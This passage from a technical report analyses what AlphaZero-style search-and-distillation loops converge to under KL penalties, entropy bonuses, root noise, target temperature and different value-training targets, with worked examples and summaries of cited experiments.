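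over all policies y. This is a regularized objective that keeps the policy near the initial one, with a weight that shrinks as training goes on. Only in the limit does the penalty disappear. So whether "the loop maximizes the evaluator's score" is a good description depends partly on how long it ran, and on how large the differences in value are compared with λ/k.

With AlphaZero's penalty, two rounds are not equivalent to one round at half the penalty weight. If the better of two actions starts at 10% probability and its value exceeds the other's by the penalty weight λ, two rounds at λ raise its probability to 56.2%, while one round at λ/2 raises it to 58.5%.

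The same algebra works when the values change. If round i uses the values q_i, then

π_k(a) is proportional to π_0(a) · exp[(q_1(a) + … + q_k(a))/λ]

The sum is k times the average of all the values so far, so the policy depends on that average, not just the latest estimates. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis of KL-regularized learning on this identity. It studies approximate value iteration, which updates the values with one step of lookahead per round instead of fully evaluating each policy.

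Averaging helps because errors with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the better action's true lead is 0.1, and the lead measured in each round has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A policy that uses only the latest measurement picks the wrong action 31% of the time. After 25 rounds, the error in the average lead has a standard deviation of 0.04, and a policy that started from an even split and uses this average has a 0.6% chance of favoring the wrong action.

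In a task with many states, a value error at one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Vieillard and colleagues prove a bound in which the loss from such errors depends on the size of the average error and grows only linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The KL penalty that produces this averaging also slows convergence. Their theorem assumes that each policy update is exact, which is generally not true with a neural network.

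In Vieillard and colleagues' analysis, the penalty appears in both the policy update and policy evaluation. AlphaZero's value network learns from game results with no such penalty. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaZero's setup. It shows that a KL penalty in the policy update alone is enough for averaging, and it extends the result to policy iteration. It also adds an entropy bonus, which makes older estimates count for less and less.

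StaQ stores the last M value networks and computes the policy from their weighted sum, which avoids the error of fitting a policy network. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, a larger M improved performance up to a point, beyond which StaQ did about as well as a program that kept every past network. Errors from successive rounds would cancel less if they were correlated, but Davey and colleagues found that the averaged error was still smaller than the latest one.

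Averaging does not remove an error that has the same sign every round. If one action's true value is 0.1 lower than the other's, but the evaluator overrates it by 0.15 every round, the worse action still has the higher average estimate, and the loop converges to it.

The exponential update can also be slow to discard outdated estimates. Suppose two actions start with equal probability, the first is valued λ below the second for ten rounds, and then the evaluator changes so that the first is valued λ above the second. The exponential update needs another ten rounds to return to equal probabilities, while AlphaZero's update gives the first action more than 50% after four. When value differences are small compared with λ, the two updates nearly agree, and AlphaZero's also approximately averages the estimates. Old estimates lose influence faster under AlphaZero's update when the differences are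 large, so the guarantees for exponential averaging don't directly apply to it.

### What the limit keeps from the start

If several actions tie for the best value, the multiplier on the ratio between any two of them is exactly 1 under either penalty, so their initial ratio never changes. If two tied actions start at 30% and 10%, and worse actions share the remaining 60%, the limit is 75% and 25%. Every mixture of the tied actions has the same score, so the initial network rather than the evaluator determines which mixture the loop converges to.

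Near-ties also take a long time to resolve. If λ is 0.044 and two moves hold nearly all the probability, with one leading the other by 0.001 in action value, the ratio of their probabilities takes about 45 rounds to change by a factor of e. A mixture that looks stable may therefore come from a loop that hasn't converged yet.

Actions that start with zero probability stay at zero under the exponential update, because multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. They can return under AlphaZero's regularizer, KL(π_θ, y), which adds no penalty for putting probability on an action that the prior excludes. Grill and colleagues assume a positive prior on every action. Without that assumption, if the prior policy is deterministic, the exact maximizer restores a missing action whose value exceeds that of the policy's action by more than λ. If the difference is 0.1 and λ is 0.044, the missing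 action gets probability 1 − 0.044/0.1, or 56%, in one round.

A search wouldn't find this solution. An action with zero prior gets no exploration bonus, and in Grill and colleagues' implementation the value of an untried action starts at the lowest value found in the tree. The search therefore never tries the action or measures its real value. So the rule that a missing action never returns holds for the search's visit counts, but it can fail for the optimization problem that the search approximates.

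A standard policy network gives every legal action a positive probability, but the search may still never visit an action whose probability is tiny. Suppose a search runs 800 simulations over two actions, with c = 1.25 and values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The familiar action has a value of 0.5 and gets the first simulation. The untried action's value estimate starts at 0, so its score is just its bonus, which grows to at most about 35 times its prior. The familiar action's score ends near 0.54, so the untried action gets no visits if its prior is below about 1.5%. Training on the visit counts then lowers its probability further, however good it really is. The convergence result for positive starting probabilities assumed that every q(a) is available to the search, but here the untried action's value is not. Many programs add random noise to the prior at the root partly to avoid this problem.

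In a real loop, q also changes between rounds once the search looks more than one move ahead, even if the evaluator is frozen. In Frankston and Howard's two-step example, going right beats going left only when a good second choice follows. Suppose both choices start at even odds and each gets the exponential update every round, with λ = 1. Going right looks worse at first, so its probability falls from 50% to 18%, then recovers to 37% and 61% as the second choice improves. In a search that trains on visit counts, a larger early drop could leave the better move with too little probability to get any visits by the time its value rose.

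## Settings that permanently change the fixed point

AlphaZero's search penalty vanishes at convergence, but under some common settings a penalty remains. We can find these settings by setting the new policy equal to the old one in the update and checking which terms remain besides the action values.

The formulas for root noise and target temperature, and all the worked examples in this section, are this report's own calculations, not published results. They hold the action values constant unless otherwise noted.

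### Entropy bonuses and fixed references

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when it is uniform. Suppose each round finds the policy y that maximizes

Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(y, π) + τ · H(y)

where π is the current policy and τ is the weight of an entropy bonus. At the maximum, the derivative is the same for every action, so

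(λ + τ) log y(a) = q(a) + λ log π(a) + constant

At a fixed point y = π, and λ log π(a) cancels from both sides. What remains is τ log π(a) = q(a) + constant, or

π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/τ)

This policy is called a softmax with temperature τ. The weight λ affects only the speed of convergence. After each round, the log ratio of two actions' probabilities is λ/(λ + τ) times as far from its final value as before. AlphaZero's penalty, KL(π, y), leads to the same fixed point because its derivative is also equal for all actions when y = π.

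With the bonus, tied actions end up equally likely instead of keeping their initial ratio.

Now replace the bonus with a penalty τ · KL(y, ρ) for straying from a reference policy ρ that never changes. Written out, −KL(y, ρ) equals H(y) + Σ_a y(a) log ρ(a). The anchor is therefore an entropy bonus plus an extra value of τ log ρ(a) for each action, and the same derivation gives

π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/τ)

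Tied actions now settle at the same relative probabilities they have under the reference policy. A loop with no anchor also passes through policies of this form, with its initial policy as ρ, but only the anchored loop stays at one of them.

Freezing the prior inside the search also creates an anchor. If every search uses ρ instead of the latest network's policy, every round returns λρ(a)/(α − q(a)), and the simulation budget becomes a permanent part of the objective. In the earlier example, where the better of two actions had a prior of 10% and led by 0.1, its probability would stay at 13% with 5 simulations and 63% with 800.

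Human play can supply the reference. The search method piKL, developed for the board game Diplomacy, penalizes departures from a policy trained to imitate human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this approach. Suppose that at a single decision humans choose a conventional move 70% of the time and a move whose value is 0.1 higher the other 30%. The better move's final share is 32% with τ = 1, 54% with τ = 0.1 and 98% with τ = 0.02. A move that the human reference never plays stays at zero for every τ, however good it is.

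### Regularized Markov decision processes

With many states, the values depend on the policy, so solving for each state separately is not enough. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by subtracting a penalty Ω from the value at every state:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))

Here q includes the discounted value of the next state, so v also includes all later penalties. Ω can be any strongly convex function, such as τ times the negative entropy or τ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference.

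Applying this equation, or the version that maximizes over policies, multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single solution. Geist and colleagues prove that the penalized problem has exactly one optimal policy, the regularized greedy policy for the optimal penalized values. An exact loop with a fixed penalty in both improvement and evaluation therefore maximizes the expected discounted sum of reward minus Ω.

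They also show that if Ω always lies between L and U, this policy loses at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) of true return in any state. For an entropy bonus of weight τ over |A| actions, the bound is τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The bound can be very loose. In the two-state example from the start (γ = 0.9), it allows a loss of 6.9 when τ = 1. The policy that maximizes the regularized return moves out of A 93% of the time and stays in B more than 99.9% of the time. It earns 35.8 from A and just under 40 from B, compared with 36 and 40 for the unregularized optimum. With τ = 10, the regularized policy moves out of A only 52% of the time, stays in B 64% of the time, and earns 15.7 and 18.0.

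With a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the original optimum remains the target. Geist and colleagues show that, without approximation errors, the average loss in true return over K rounds then falls in proportion to 1/K. They left open the case that combines this penalty with a fixed one. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses such a combination and proves that its values never get worse in any state from one round to the next. The corresponding Bellman operator has the optimal regularized action values as its fixed point, so only the fixed penalty changes the fixed point.

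The fixed point also depends on whether evaluation includes the entropy bonus. Suppose that going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a choice among ten actions that all earn 0.9. With τ = 0.1 and no discounting, the entropy available after going right is worth 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23. If the loop includes this bonus in the value, going right has a value of 1.13 and the policy chooses it 79% of the time. If the loop applies the bonus only when it updates the policy, going right has a value of 0.9 and the policy chooses it 27% of the time.

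The second loop still maximizes value plus entropy at each position, taking its later behaviour as given. But its policy does not maximize the total return plus all the entropy bonuses, since the first loop's policy scores higher on that total. Identifying the objective therefore requires checking the value network's targets as well as whether the policy update has an entropy term.

### Noise in the prior

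Random noise in the root prior also changes the fixed point. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scale AlphaZero's noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, uses the mixture

P(a) = 0.75 · P_raw(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

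where P_raw is the network's policy and η is a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which with KataGo's settings concentrates most of the noise on a few moves.

Replace η with its average, the uniform distribution, and take the two-action case in which each round replaced p with √p. The search now takes the square root of the noised prior, so a fixed point satisfies

p² = 0.75p + 0.125

The solution is p ≈ 0.89, whereas the loop without noise converged to p = 1. The worse action keeps about 11% of the probability no matter how long training continues.

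The same calculation works for any number of actions. Let ε be the share of noise. Putting the noised prior into AlphaZero's exact solution, and requiring the output to equal the current policy, gives

π(a) = λ · [(1 − ε)π(a) + εη(a)] / (α − q(a))

Collecting the terms in π(a) leaves

π(a) = ελ · η(a) / (α′ − q(a))

with α′ = α − (1 − ε)λ. This is AlphaZero's formula again, with the noise distribution as the prior and a weight of ελ. The policy therefore maximizes Σ q(a)π(a) − ελ · KL(η, π). The part of the penalty that refers to the network's own policy vanishes, but the share that came from the noise becomes an anchor.

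Since λ shrinks as simulations increase, the search budget now affects where the loop converges as well as how fast. With two actions, c = 1.25, 25% uniform noise and a lead of 0.1, the better action's probability converges to 71% with 5 simulations, 83% with 50 and 95% with 800.

Real noise varies from one search to the next, but this barely changes the fixed point in the square-root example. In the most extreme case, a coin flip gives all the noise to one action or the other, and the fixed point falls only from 0.890 to 0.886. Any other random noise with a uniform average gives a fixed point between these two values. With hundreds of moves and few simulations, the formula is less reliable because many moves with a little noise get no visits.

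### Keeping exploration out of the target

Noise helps only if the search looks at a noised move long enough to discover that it is good. Wu found in informal tests that a good move could get a poor first evaluation, after which the search abandoned it. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has received at least one playout (its term for a simulation) a minimum of

n_forced(a) = √(2 · P(a) · N)

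playouts, where P is the noised prior and N the total so far. A move with a noised prior of 5% gets at least 10 playouts out of 1,000.

Most noised moves are bad, and training on the raw counts would teach the network to play them. KataGo avoids this by editing the counts before using them as a target, which Wu calls policy target pruning:

1. Find the move with the most playouts.
2. From every other move, subtract up to n_forced playouts, stopping before its selection score would reach that of the most-visited move. The value estimates stay fixed during this step.
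3. Remove any move left with a single playout.

Suppose the move with the 5% prior trails the best move by 1 in value. Under KataGo's ordinary selection rule, its bonus after one playout is about 0.87, which is too small for the rule to select it again, so pruning cuts it from 10 playouts to 1 and then removes it. A move that turns out to be about as good as the best one keeps its playouts, because subtracting any would raise its score too far.

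Pruning removes the forced playouts of bad moves from the target, but it does not necessarily eliminate the anchor. In Wu's notation, the selection score at the root includes the noised prior, so visits that the noise attracts through the ordinary exploration bonus can survive pruning, unless the move has only one visit left.

In a two-day training run without forced playouts and pruning, KataGo reached 1,276 Elo, compared with 1,329 with them. Wu estimates that the run without them needed 1.25 times as much training as the full version to reach 1,276. The benefit was small early on and grew later, which is consistent with the techniques changing where the policy converges. But the run removed both techniques together, so the gain could come from better exploration as well as from cleaner targets. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) also reports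 more efficient learning after adding both techniques to a different AlphaZero variant.

A more radical option is to leave visit counts out of the target. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) trains the network to maximize the expected return when it chooses one move and tree search chooses all the others. The gradient at a position is Σ_a ∇π(a) q(a), where q is the search's value estimate. At a single position this objective contains no penalty, so its maximum puts all the probability on the best-valued moves. Across a variety of board games, the resulting policies had much lower entropy than policies trained on visit counts and were at least as strong, in some games significantly stronger.

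A proximal penalty also leaves some exploration in the policy until the loop converges, so the higher entropy of the visit-trained policies does not show that they would have stayed exploratory forever. The alternative has its own weakness, because its gradient almost disappears for an action with very low probability. Soemers and colleagues ran into this in Yavalath, where a line of four wins but making a line of three first loses. Their program often learned to recognize lines of three before lines of four, so it gave low probability to winning moves that also completed a three. It had trouble correcting this even after it could recognize a four.

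### Target temperature

A program can also sharpen or flatten the search output before the network copies it, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 leaves the target unchanged, while T near 0 copies only the most probable action. With the exponential update, one round becomes

π′(a) is proportional to [π(a) · exp(q(a)/λ)]^(1/T)

Setting π′ = π gives (T − 1) log π(a) = q(a)/λ + constant, so for T above 1 the fixed point is a softmax of q with temperature λ(T − 1). The whole update is identical to one with an entropy bonus of weight λ(T − 1). If T = 1.25 and the better of two actions leads by 0.1 in q, its probability converges to 73% when λ is 0.40 and to above 99.9% when λ is 0.044.

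For T below 1, the same equation still has a solution, but the loop moves away from it. Let z be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the better and the worse action, and let d be the better action's lead in value. Each round replaces z with (z + d/λ)/T. If z starts above −d/[λ(1 − T)], it grows without limit and the policy converges to the better action, but if z starts below that value, the policy converges to the worse one.

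With T = 0.5 and a lead equal to λ, the threshold is a probability of 12% for the better action:

| Round | Start at 15% | Start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 28% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 53% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.6% |

In the first round of the right-hand column, search raises the probability of the better action from 10% to 23%. Sharpening then cuts it to 8.4%, so the network trains on a target that is worse than its current policy by the evaluator's values. Because the initial policy determines which action the loop converges to, no objective built only from the action values can identify the endpoint.

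AlphaZero's penalty responds more strongly to a rare good action. When the better action's lead equals λ, T must be below 0.5 to lock in the worse action, but when the lead is smaller, any T below 1 can do it. In the extreme case, where only the most probable action is copied, the square-root rule eliminates the better action in one round if its starting probability is below 25%.

AlphaZero appears to have trained with T = 1, since Wu states that its policy target is the playout distribution. The 2017 preprint leaves some doubt because it describes the search probabilities as either proportional to the visit counts or greedy. At T = 1, temperature does not change the fixed point, so the root noise is the remaining permanent influence.

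A search can also apply a temperature to its prior. KataGo uses 1.03 at the root to make the policy converge more stably, an idea Wu took from another Go program. In the exponential form, this acts like an entropy bonus of weight λ(1 − 1/1.03), or about 3% of λ.

Changing the selection rule can unintentionally introduce a temperature. When all values are equal, AlphaZero's rule visits actions roughly in proportion to the prior. Wu found in informal tests that this proportionality seemed important for convergence. If the bonus were divided by (1 + n)² instead of 1 + n, visits would be roughly proportional to the square root of the prior, as they would be with a temperature of T = 2. Wu also observed that other selection formulas can disrupt training even when they make the program stronger in matches.

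### KLENT: an entropy bonus with a moving penalty

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests KLENT, a loop whose limit depends on an entropy bonus. During training, KLENT estimates action values with a network instead of searching, then computes an improved policy from the first formula in this section, with λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.03. It plays training games with the improved policy and trains the policy network to copy it, using the same cross-entropy loss as AlphaZero.

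Ota and colleagues prove convergence for games with a maximum length, working backwards from the end. One move before the end, the action values depend only on the result, so they stay constant once learned. The policy there converges to the softmax, closing about 23% of the remaining gap in log ratios each round. After that, positions one move earlier also have stable values, and the argument repeats back to the start. The limit satisfies

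π(a|s) is proportional to exp(q_π(s, a)/τ)

KLENT does not add entropy to the returns, so q_π is the ordinary expected result. In a two-player game, q_π also depends on the opponent, so the limit is an equilibrium.

The prediction was tested on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total, and the first to reach 7 wins. The first player can always win by opening with 1. With τ = 1, the formula gives a policy much weaker than optimal play, which opens with 1 only 77% of the time and takes the immediate win from a total of 5 only 88% of the time. After 2,000 games, KLENT's policy and values matched this theoretical limit. After 100 games, positions near the end of the game were closer to the limit than those near the start, as the proof suggests.

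The researchers also removed each penalty in turn on five board games: Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Without the entropy bonus, performance fell in all five. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy dropped quickly to nearly zero. A purely proximal penalty should drive entropy to nearly zero, but it should not lower the win rate if the values are accurate. The win rate probably fell because the policy stopped exploring before its value estimates were good enough. Removing the KL penalty does not change the predicted fixed point, but in the experiments it made the policy change more abruptly between rounds and perform worse.

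A variant that had an entropy term but no KL penalty, and that also counted entropy in the returns, won 14% of its games in 9×9 Go after 800 million simulator evaluations, compared with 89% for KLENT. Because the variant differed in both ways, the result does not isolate the effect of counting entropy in the values.

KLENT needed 75 million simulator evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million. Counting simulator evaluations favors methods without search, since the AlphaZero programs used 32 simulations for each training move, but those simulations are computation that training with search requires. In test matches where all programs used 800 simulations per move, KLENT won 77% on average, Gumbel AlphaZero 54% and AlphaZero 32%. Ota and colleagues caution that faster learning does not imply a stronger final player when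 computation is unlimited.

The learning curves come from a version of KLENT that always plays the network's most probable move, so they don't show how much the randomness preserved by the entropy bonus weakens play. At τ = 0.03, if one of two moves is worse by 0.1, the policy still gives it about 3% of the probability in the limit.

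## What the evaluator is trained on, and what the policy then maximizes

The fixed points derived so far mostly take the action values as given. In practice, those values come from an evaluator, and what it is trained on determines whether the final policy maximizes the evaluator's score or the true return. A designer can freeze the evaluator, refit it to the real outcomes of the current policy, or train it on its own estimates of later positions (bootstrapping).

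To isolate the effect, we assume for now that the search is exact, the network copies it perfectly, and the loop has none of the permanent penalties just described. Worked examples without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### A frozen evaluator

For any evaluator v, let Tv be the scores that result from looking one step ahead:

(Tv)(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

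In this notation the Bellman optimality equation is v⋆ = Tv⋆. Applying T to v a total of h times gives the score of the best h-step plan from each state, which is h steps of real reward plus γ^h times the evaluator's score for the final state. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) note in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the first action of this plan is the one-step greedy action for T^(h−1)v. Searching deeper with a frozen evaluator is therefore the same as searching one step with a different frozen evaluator. The action values never change, so the earlier convergence results apply and the loop converges to the h-step greedy policy.

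Take the two-state example again, with the frozen evaluator that wrongly rates A at 50 and B at 40. The policy takes the action with the higher score in each state:

| Search depth h | A: stay / move | B: stay / move | Policy | True return from A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 / 36 | 40 / 45 | stay in A, move out of B | 10 / 9 |
| 2 | 42.4 / 40.5 | 44.5 / 41.4 | stay in A, stay in B | 10 / 40 |
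| 3 | 39.2 / 40.1 | 44.1 / 38.2 | move out of A, stay in B | 36 / 40 |

With h = 2, the policy maximizes a mixture of the true return and the evaluator's score, in which the score's weight γ^h falls as the search deepens. Here it neither heads for the state the evaluator scores highest nor maximizes the true return. By h = 3, the real rewards outweigh the evaluator's error and the policy is optimal. Only differences between scores affect the policy, because adding the same constant to every state's score changes every plan's value equally.

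The h-step score applies to each decision separately, and the behaviour that results from a series of decisions can score lower. From B, the best two-step plan is to stay once, collect 4, and then leave for the overrated A, for a score of 4 + 0.81 × 50 = 44.5. But after staying once, the program plans again and finds that the best plan is still to stay once more before leaving. It therefore never leaves, and its behaviour scores 4 + 3.6 + 0.81 × 40 = 40 by the same two-step measure. The postponement happens to help here, because B is the better place to be.

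A tree search also reaches different depths along different lines, so its horizon varies. Near the end of a game, many lines may reach a final result inside the tree, and the search scores those lines by that result instead of using the evaluator.

### An evaluator fitted to real outcomes

If the loop refits the evaluator to the current policy's outcomes after every round, the policy at an exact fixed point is optimal for the true return, whatever the search depth.

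To prove this, let T_π be the lookahead that follows π instead of maximizing, and suppose another round leaves both π and v unchanged. Then π is h-step greedy for v, and v = v_π because the evaluator fits π's outcomes exactly.

1. Since v is the value of π, T_π v = v. The best action is at least as good as π's action, so Tv ≥ v in every state.
2. T preserves inequalities. Applying it repeatedly gives v ≤ Tv ≤ T²v ≤ … ≤ T^h v.
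3. Let w = T^(h−1)v. Being h-step greedy means that T_π w = Tw, and by step 2, Tw ≥ w. So T_π w ≥ w.
4. T_π also preserves inequalities, so w ≤ T_π w ≤ T_π² w ≤ … . This sequence converges to v_π, which is v, and therefore w ≤ v.
5. If h is at least 2, steps 2 and 4 give v ≤ Tv ≤ w ≤ v, so Tv = v. If h = 1, then w = v and being greedy gives Tv = T_π v = v directly.

The evaluator therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. For discounted problems with bounded rewards, this equation has exactly one solution, v⋆, and a policy is optimal if and only if it takes a best action in every state according to v⋆ (Bertsekas, 2022, lecture slides *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*). So v = v⋆, and since T_π v = Tv, π takes a best action in every state and is optimal.

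At this fixed point, the policy maximizes both the evaluator's score and the true return, but only because the evaluator has learned that policy's returns. Changing the scores makes the two objectives differ. If someone adds 100 to A's score, the policy changes permanently when the evaluator is frozen, whereas an evaluator fitted to outcomes loses the extra 100 at the next refit.

The proof assumes a search that compares every action, but AlphaZero's penalized step can get stuck at a deterministic policy. However, if the loop starts with some probability on every action and uses a one-step search with correct values, it cannot settle on a suboptimal policy. Suppose it did, and some action's value exceeded the state's value by δ. Each round multiplies that action's probability by λ/(α − q(a)), where α is λ plus the new policy's average value. Near the supposed limit, the multiplier is about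 λ/(λ − δ), which is more than 1 (if δ is λ or more, no such limit is possible). The action's probability would keep growing, so the policy would not have settled.

Correct values in every state are a strong requirement, since a loop learns outcomes only for states it visits. Suppose every episode of the two-state example starts in A, the policy stays there, and the evaluator has an outdated score of 5 for B. One-step search gives 10 for staying and 4.5 for moving, so the policy never visits B and the loop never corrects the score. With two-step search, the best plan that starts by moving returns to A immediately and scores 8.1, still below 10. With three-step search, a plan that starts by moving can stay in B once and collect the reward of 4 before returning to A, so it scores 10.89 and the search chooses to move.

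In *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning With Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) prove convergence under conditions that address this problem. They describe AlphaZero as, in essence, policy iteration that estimates values from played-out games. Their algorithm keeps a table of values, plays one trajectory per round with the h-step greedy policy, and moves the value of each visited state part of the way towards the return that followed. The values converge to the optimum with probability 1 if trajectories can start in any state, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the search is deep enough.

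"Deep enough" means, in the notation used here, that

γ^(h−1) + 2(1 + γ^m) γ^(h−1)/(1 − γ) < 1

where m is the number of real rewards in each return. With complete outcomes (m very large), this requires h = 30 at γ = 0.9 and h = 529 at γ = 0.99. An exact search to such depths is impossible in most problems, and the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a loop with a shallower search may also converge. The theorem never covers one-step search, because at h = 1 the first term alone equals 1. Whether the one-step version converges is a well-known open problem.

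### Whose results the values predict

AlphaZero's value network predicts the results of play with search, not the results the network would get without it. During training, the player also explores, through noise at the root of the search and some randomness in its final choice of move. The values therefore do not predict tournament results either, because in a tournament the program still searches but plays the most-visited move.

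At an exact fixed point without exploration, all of these players would behave identically. Before that point, a position may be winning for a player that runs 1,600 simulations before every move but losing for the network alone, which might misplay the continuation. Someone who deploys the network without search and uses its value estimates to choose moves could end up in positions that only the searching player can win.

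Exploration changes the objective even at the fixed point. Suppose a one-step search picks the best action, but the player takes it only with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an action from a fixed distribution u. Values fitted to its games then satisfy

v(s) = (1 − ε) · max_a q(s, a) + ε · Σ_a u(a) q(s, a)

This is the Bellman optimality equation for a different environment, which overrides the chosen action with a random one with probability ε. The loop still maximizes a true return, but it is the return of an agent that will sometimes move randomly in future. If deployment removes the random moves, the policy may be too cautious.

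*Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, 2020) demonstrates the problem in a gridworld. The player starts at the left end of a corridor and can move up, right or down from every cell. Moving up ends the game with a reward of 0, moving down ends it with −1, and reaching the far right earns 0.1, so the best policy is to keep going right.

A small amount of exploration makes that policy look bad. Without discounting, if a player randomly moves down 2% of the time in each cell and otherwise always goes right, a cell five moves from the reward is worth −0.006. From six moves away, going up and stopping at 0 is better.

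Willemsen and colleagues compared four value targets, which differ in how much of the exploration they include:

| Target | What the value estimate learns to predict |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The final result of the training game |
| soft-Z | The search's average value at the root |
| A0C | The search's average value after the most-visited move |
| A0GB | The score at the end of the line of most-visited moves |

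The soft-Z average includes simulations of exploratory moves. A0GB, the proposed alternative, excludes them by following the most-visited move at every position until it reaches a leaf of the search tree. The target is the value estimate at that leaf, or the actual result if the game has ended there. This target is noisier than the average because it relies on a single score and because positions deep in the tree have few visits from which to identify the best move.

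The experiment used a corridor of length 8, a table in place of the network, and 100 simulations per move. After 40,000 games, only A0GB had learned to prefer going right in every cell. Training with AlphaZero's target had reached the seventh cell 14 times, compared with 540 for A0GB. With the other targets, exploration lowered the values for the corridor, so the player rarely went far enough along it to learn about the reward. In a note, the 2021 journal version distinguishes this permanent bias from the temporary bias caused by a table's initial values.

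On Connect Four and 6×6 Breakthrough, AlphaZero's target learned significantly more slowly than the other three and ended up weaker, even though Willemsen and colleagues had tuned the exploration settings for it. But the three alternatives performed almost equally well, including soft-Z, which keeps the search's exploration. If removing exploration were the main benefit, A0GB should have been clearly ahead. A more likely explanation for much of the gain is that a single game result is a very noisy label for an early position, and a search average is less noisy. Willemsen and colleagues also suggest that noise may have mattered more than bias in these games, or that limited tuning hid the differences.

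A0GB was less sensitive than AlphaZero's target to how randomly moves were selected during training, as expected if its values no longer depend on how often the player explores.

### An evaluator trained on its own estimates

The three alternative targets all bootstrap, since they contain the network's scores for positions inside the tree. A common form adds m real rewards to the old score of the state reached after m steps. In the notation above, the new evaluator is (T_π)^m v.

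Bootstrapping does not change the exact fixed points. When γ is below 1, the only solution to v = (T_π)^m v is v = v_π, so the evaluator has the policy's true values even though its training targets were computed without waiting for a final outcome. The proof above then applies, and the policy maximizes the true return.

Without discounting (γ = 1), scores can be self-consistent but wrong. If two states lead only to each other and give no reward, scoring both 7 is self-consistent, and so is giving both any other number. Board games usually have γ = 1 but avoid this problem because they end. The game's result fixes the value of the last position, and correct values then spread backwards from there.

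What bootstrapping can change is whether the loop gets to the fixed point. Efroni and colleagues studied a natural scheme that chooses moves by h-step search and evaluates the resulting policy with m real rewards and the old scores. With h = 1, every round brings the evaluator closer to the optimum, multiplying its largest error by at most γ. One would expect a deeper search to help, but for h above 1 the factor becomes

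γ^m + γ^h

At γ = 0.9, m = 1 and h = 2, the factor is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so a round can increase the largest error by 71%. With γ and h unchanged, the factor falls below 1 only when m is at least 16.

Efroni and colleagues show that the bound is tight with an example that has four states:

- From s0, the agent can go up to s3 for a reward of 1, or right to s1 for a reward of (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ), which is 1.9 here.
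- In s3, it stays forever and gets 1 per step.
- From s1, it can stay or go right to s2, both for no reward.
- In s2, it stays forever and gets nothing.

Going up from s0 is worth 10, and going right is worth 1.9. The initial evaluator scores s1 at −10 and everything else at 0, so its largest error is 10.

Two-step search from s0 gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for going up. Going right also gives 1.9, because the agent can escape from the badly rated s1 to s2, which has a score of 0. The tie allows the policy to go right, and a slightly higher reward for doing so would make the choice strict. The one-step evaluation then adds the reward of 1.9 to the old score of s1, without counting the escape that justified the move, and gets 1.9 − 9 = −7.1.

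| State | Optimal value | Initial score | New score, from old scores | New score, from the tree's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 10 | 0 | −7.1 | 1.9 |
| s1 | 0 | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Largest error | | 10 | 17.1 | 8.1 |

The last column shows the remedy, which is to replace v with T^(h−1)v, the improved score of each state one step below the root. The search has already computed these values to choose its move, so using them requires no extra computation, and it restores a factor of γ^h (0.81 here) for every m. Backing up the root's own search value also works.

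A factor above 1 does not mean the loop diverges. If the example continues with the old scores, the next search selects going up from s0 (2.71 against 1.9), and the largest error drops from 17.1 to 8.1. Efroni and colleagues say they did not prove that the faulty scheme can fail to converge, and it did converge in their noiseless tests on gridworlds with γ = 0.97. It needed up to ten times as many simulator calls as the corrected scheme, though the gap narrowed as m grew. When they added random errors to the evaluation and stopped both schemes after 4 million calls, the corrected scheme had generally found better policies, especially with small m.

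Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could improve by backing up its tree's values. The tight factor is weak evidence for this because AlphaGo Zero trains on complete games, and as m grows, γ^m vanishes and the two schemes become the same algorithm. The board-game experiments by Willemsen and colleagues are more direct evidence, since soft-Z and A0C back up values from the tree and learning was faster with them than with final results. The theory is more useful as a warning about loops that search several steps ahead but train the evaluator on only a few real rewards.

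### Value iteration without a tree search

If h and m equal 1, the corrected scheme reduces to replacing v with Tv. This is value iteration, which never evaluates a policy. Its only fixed point is v⋆, and the greedy policy for v⋆ maximizes the true return.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared a neural version of this algorithm with AlphaZero. Their program plays against itself, choosing a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move that looks best one step ahead. It trains a value network towards

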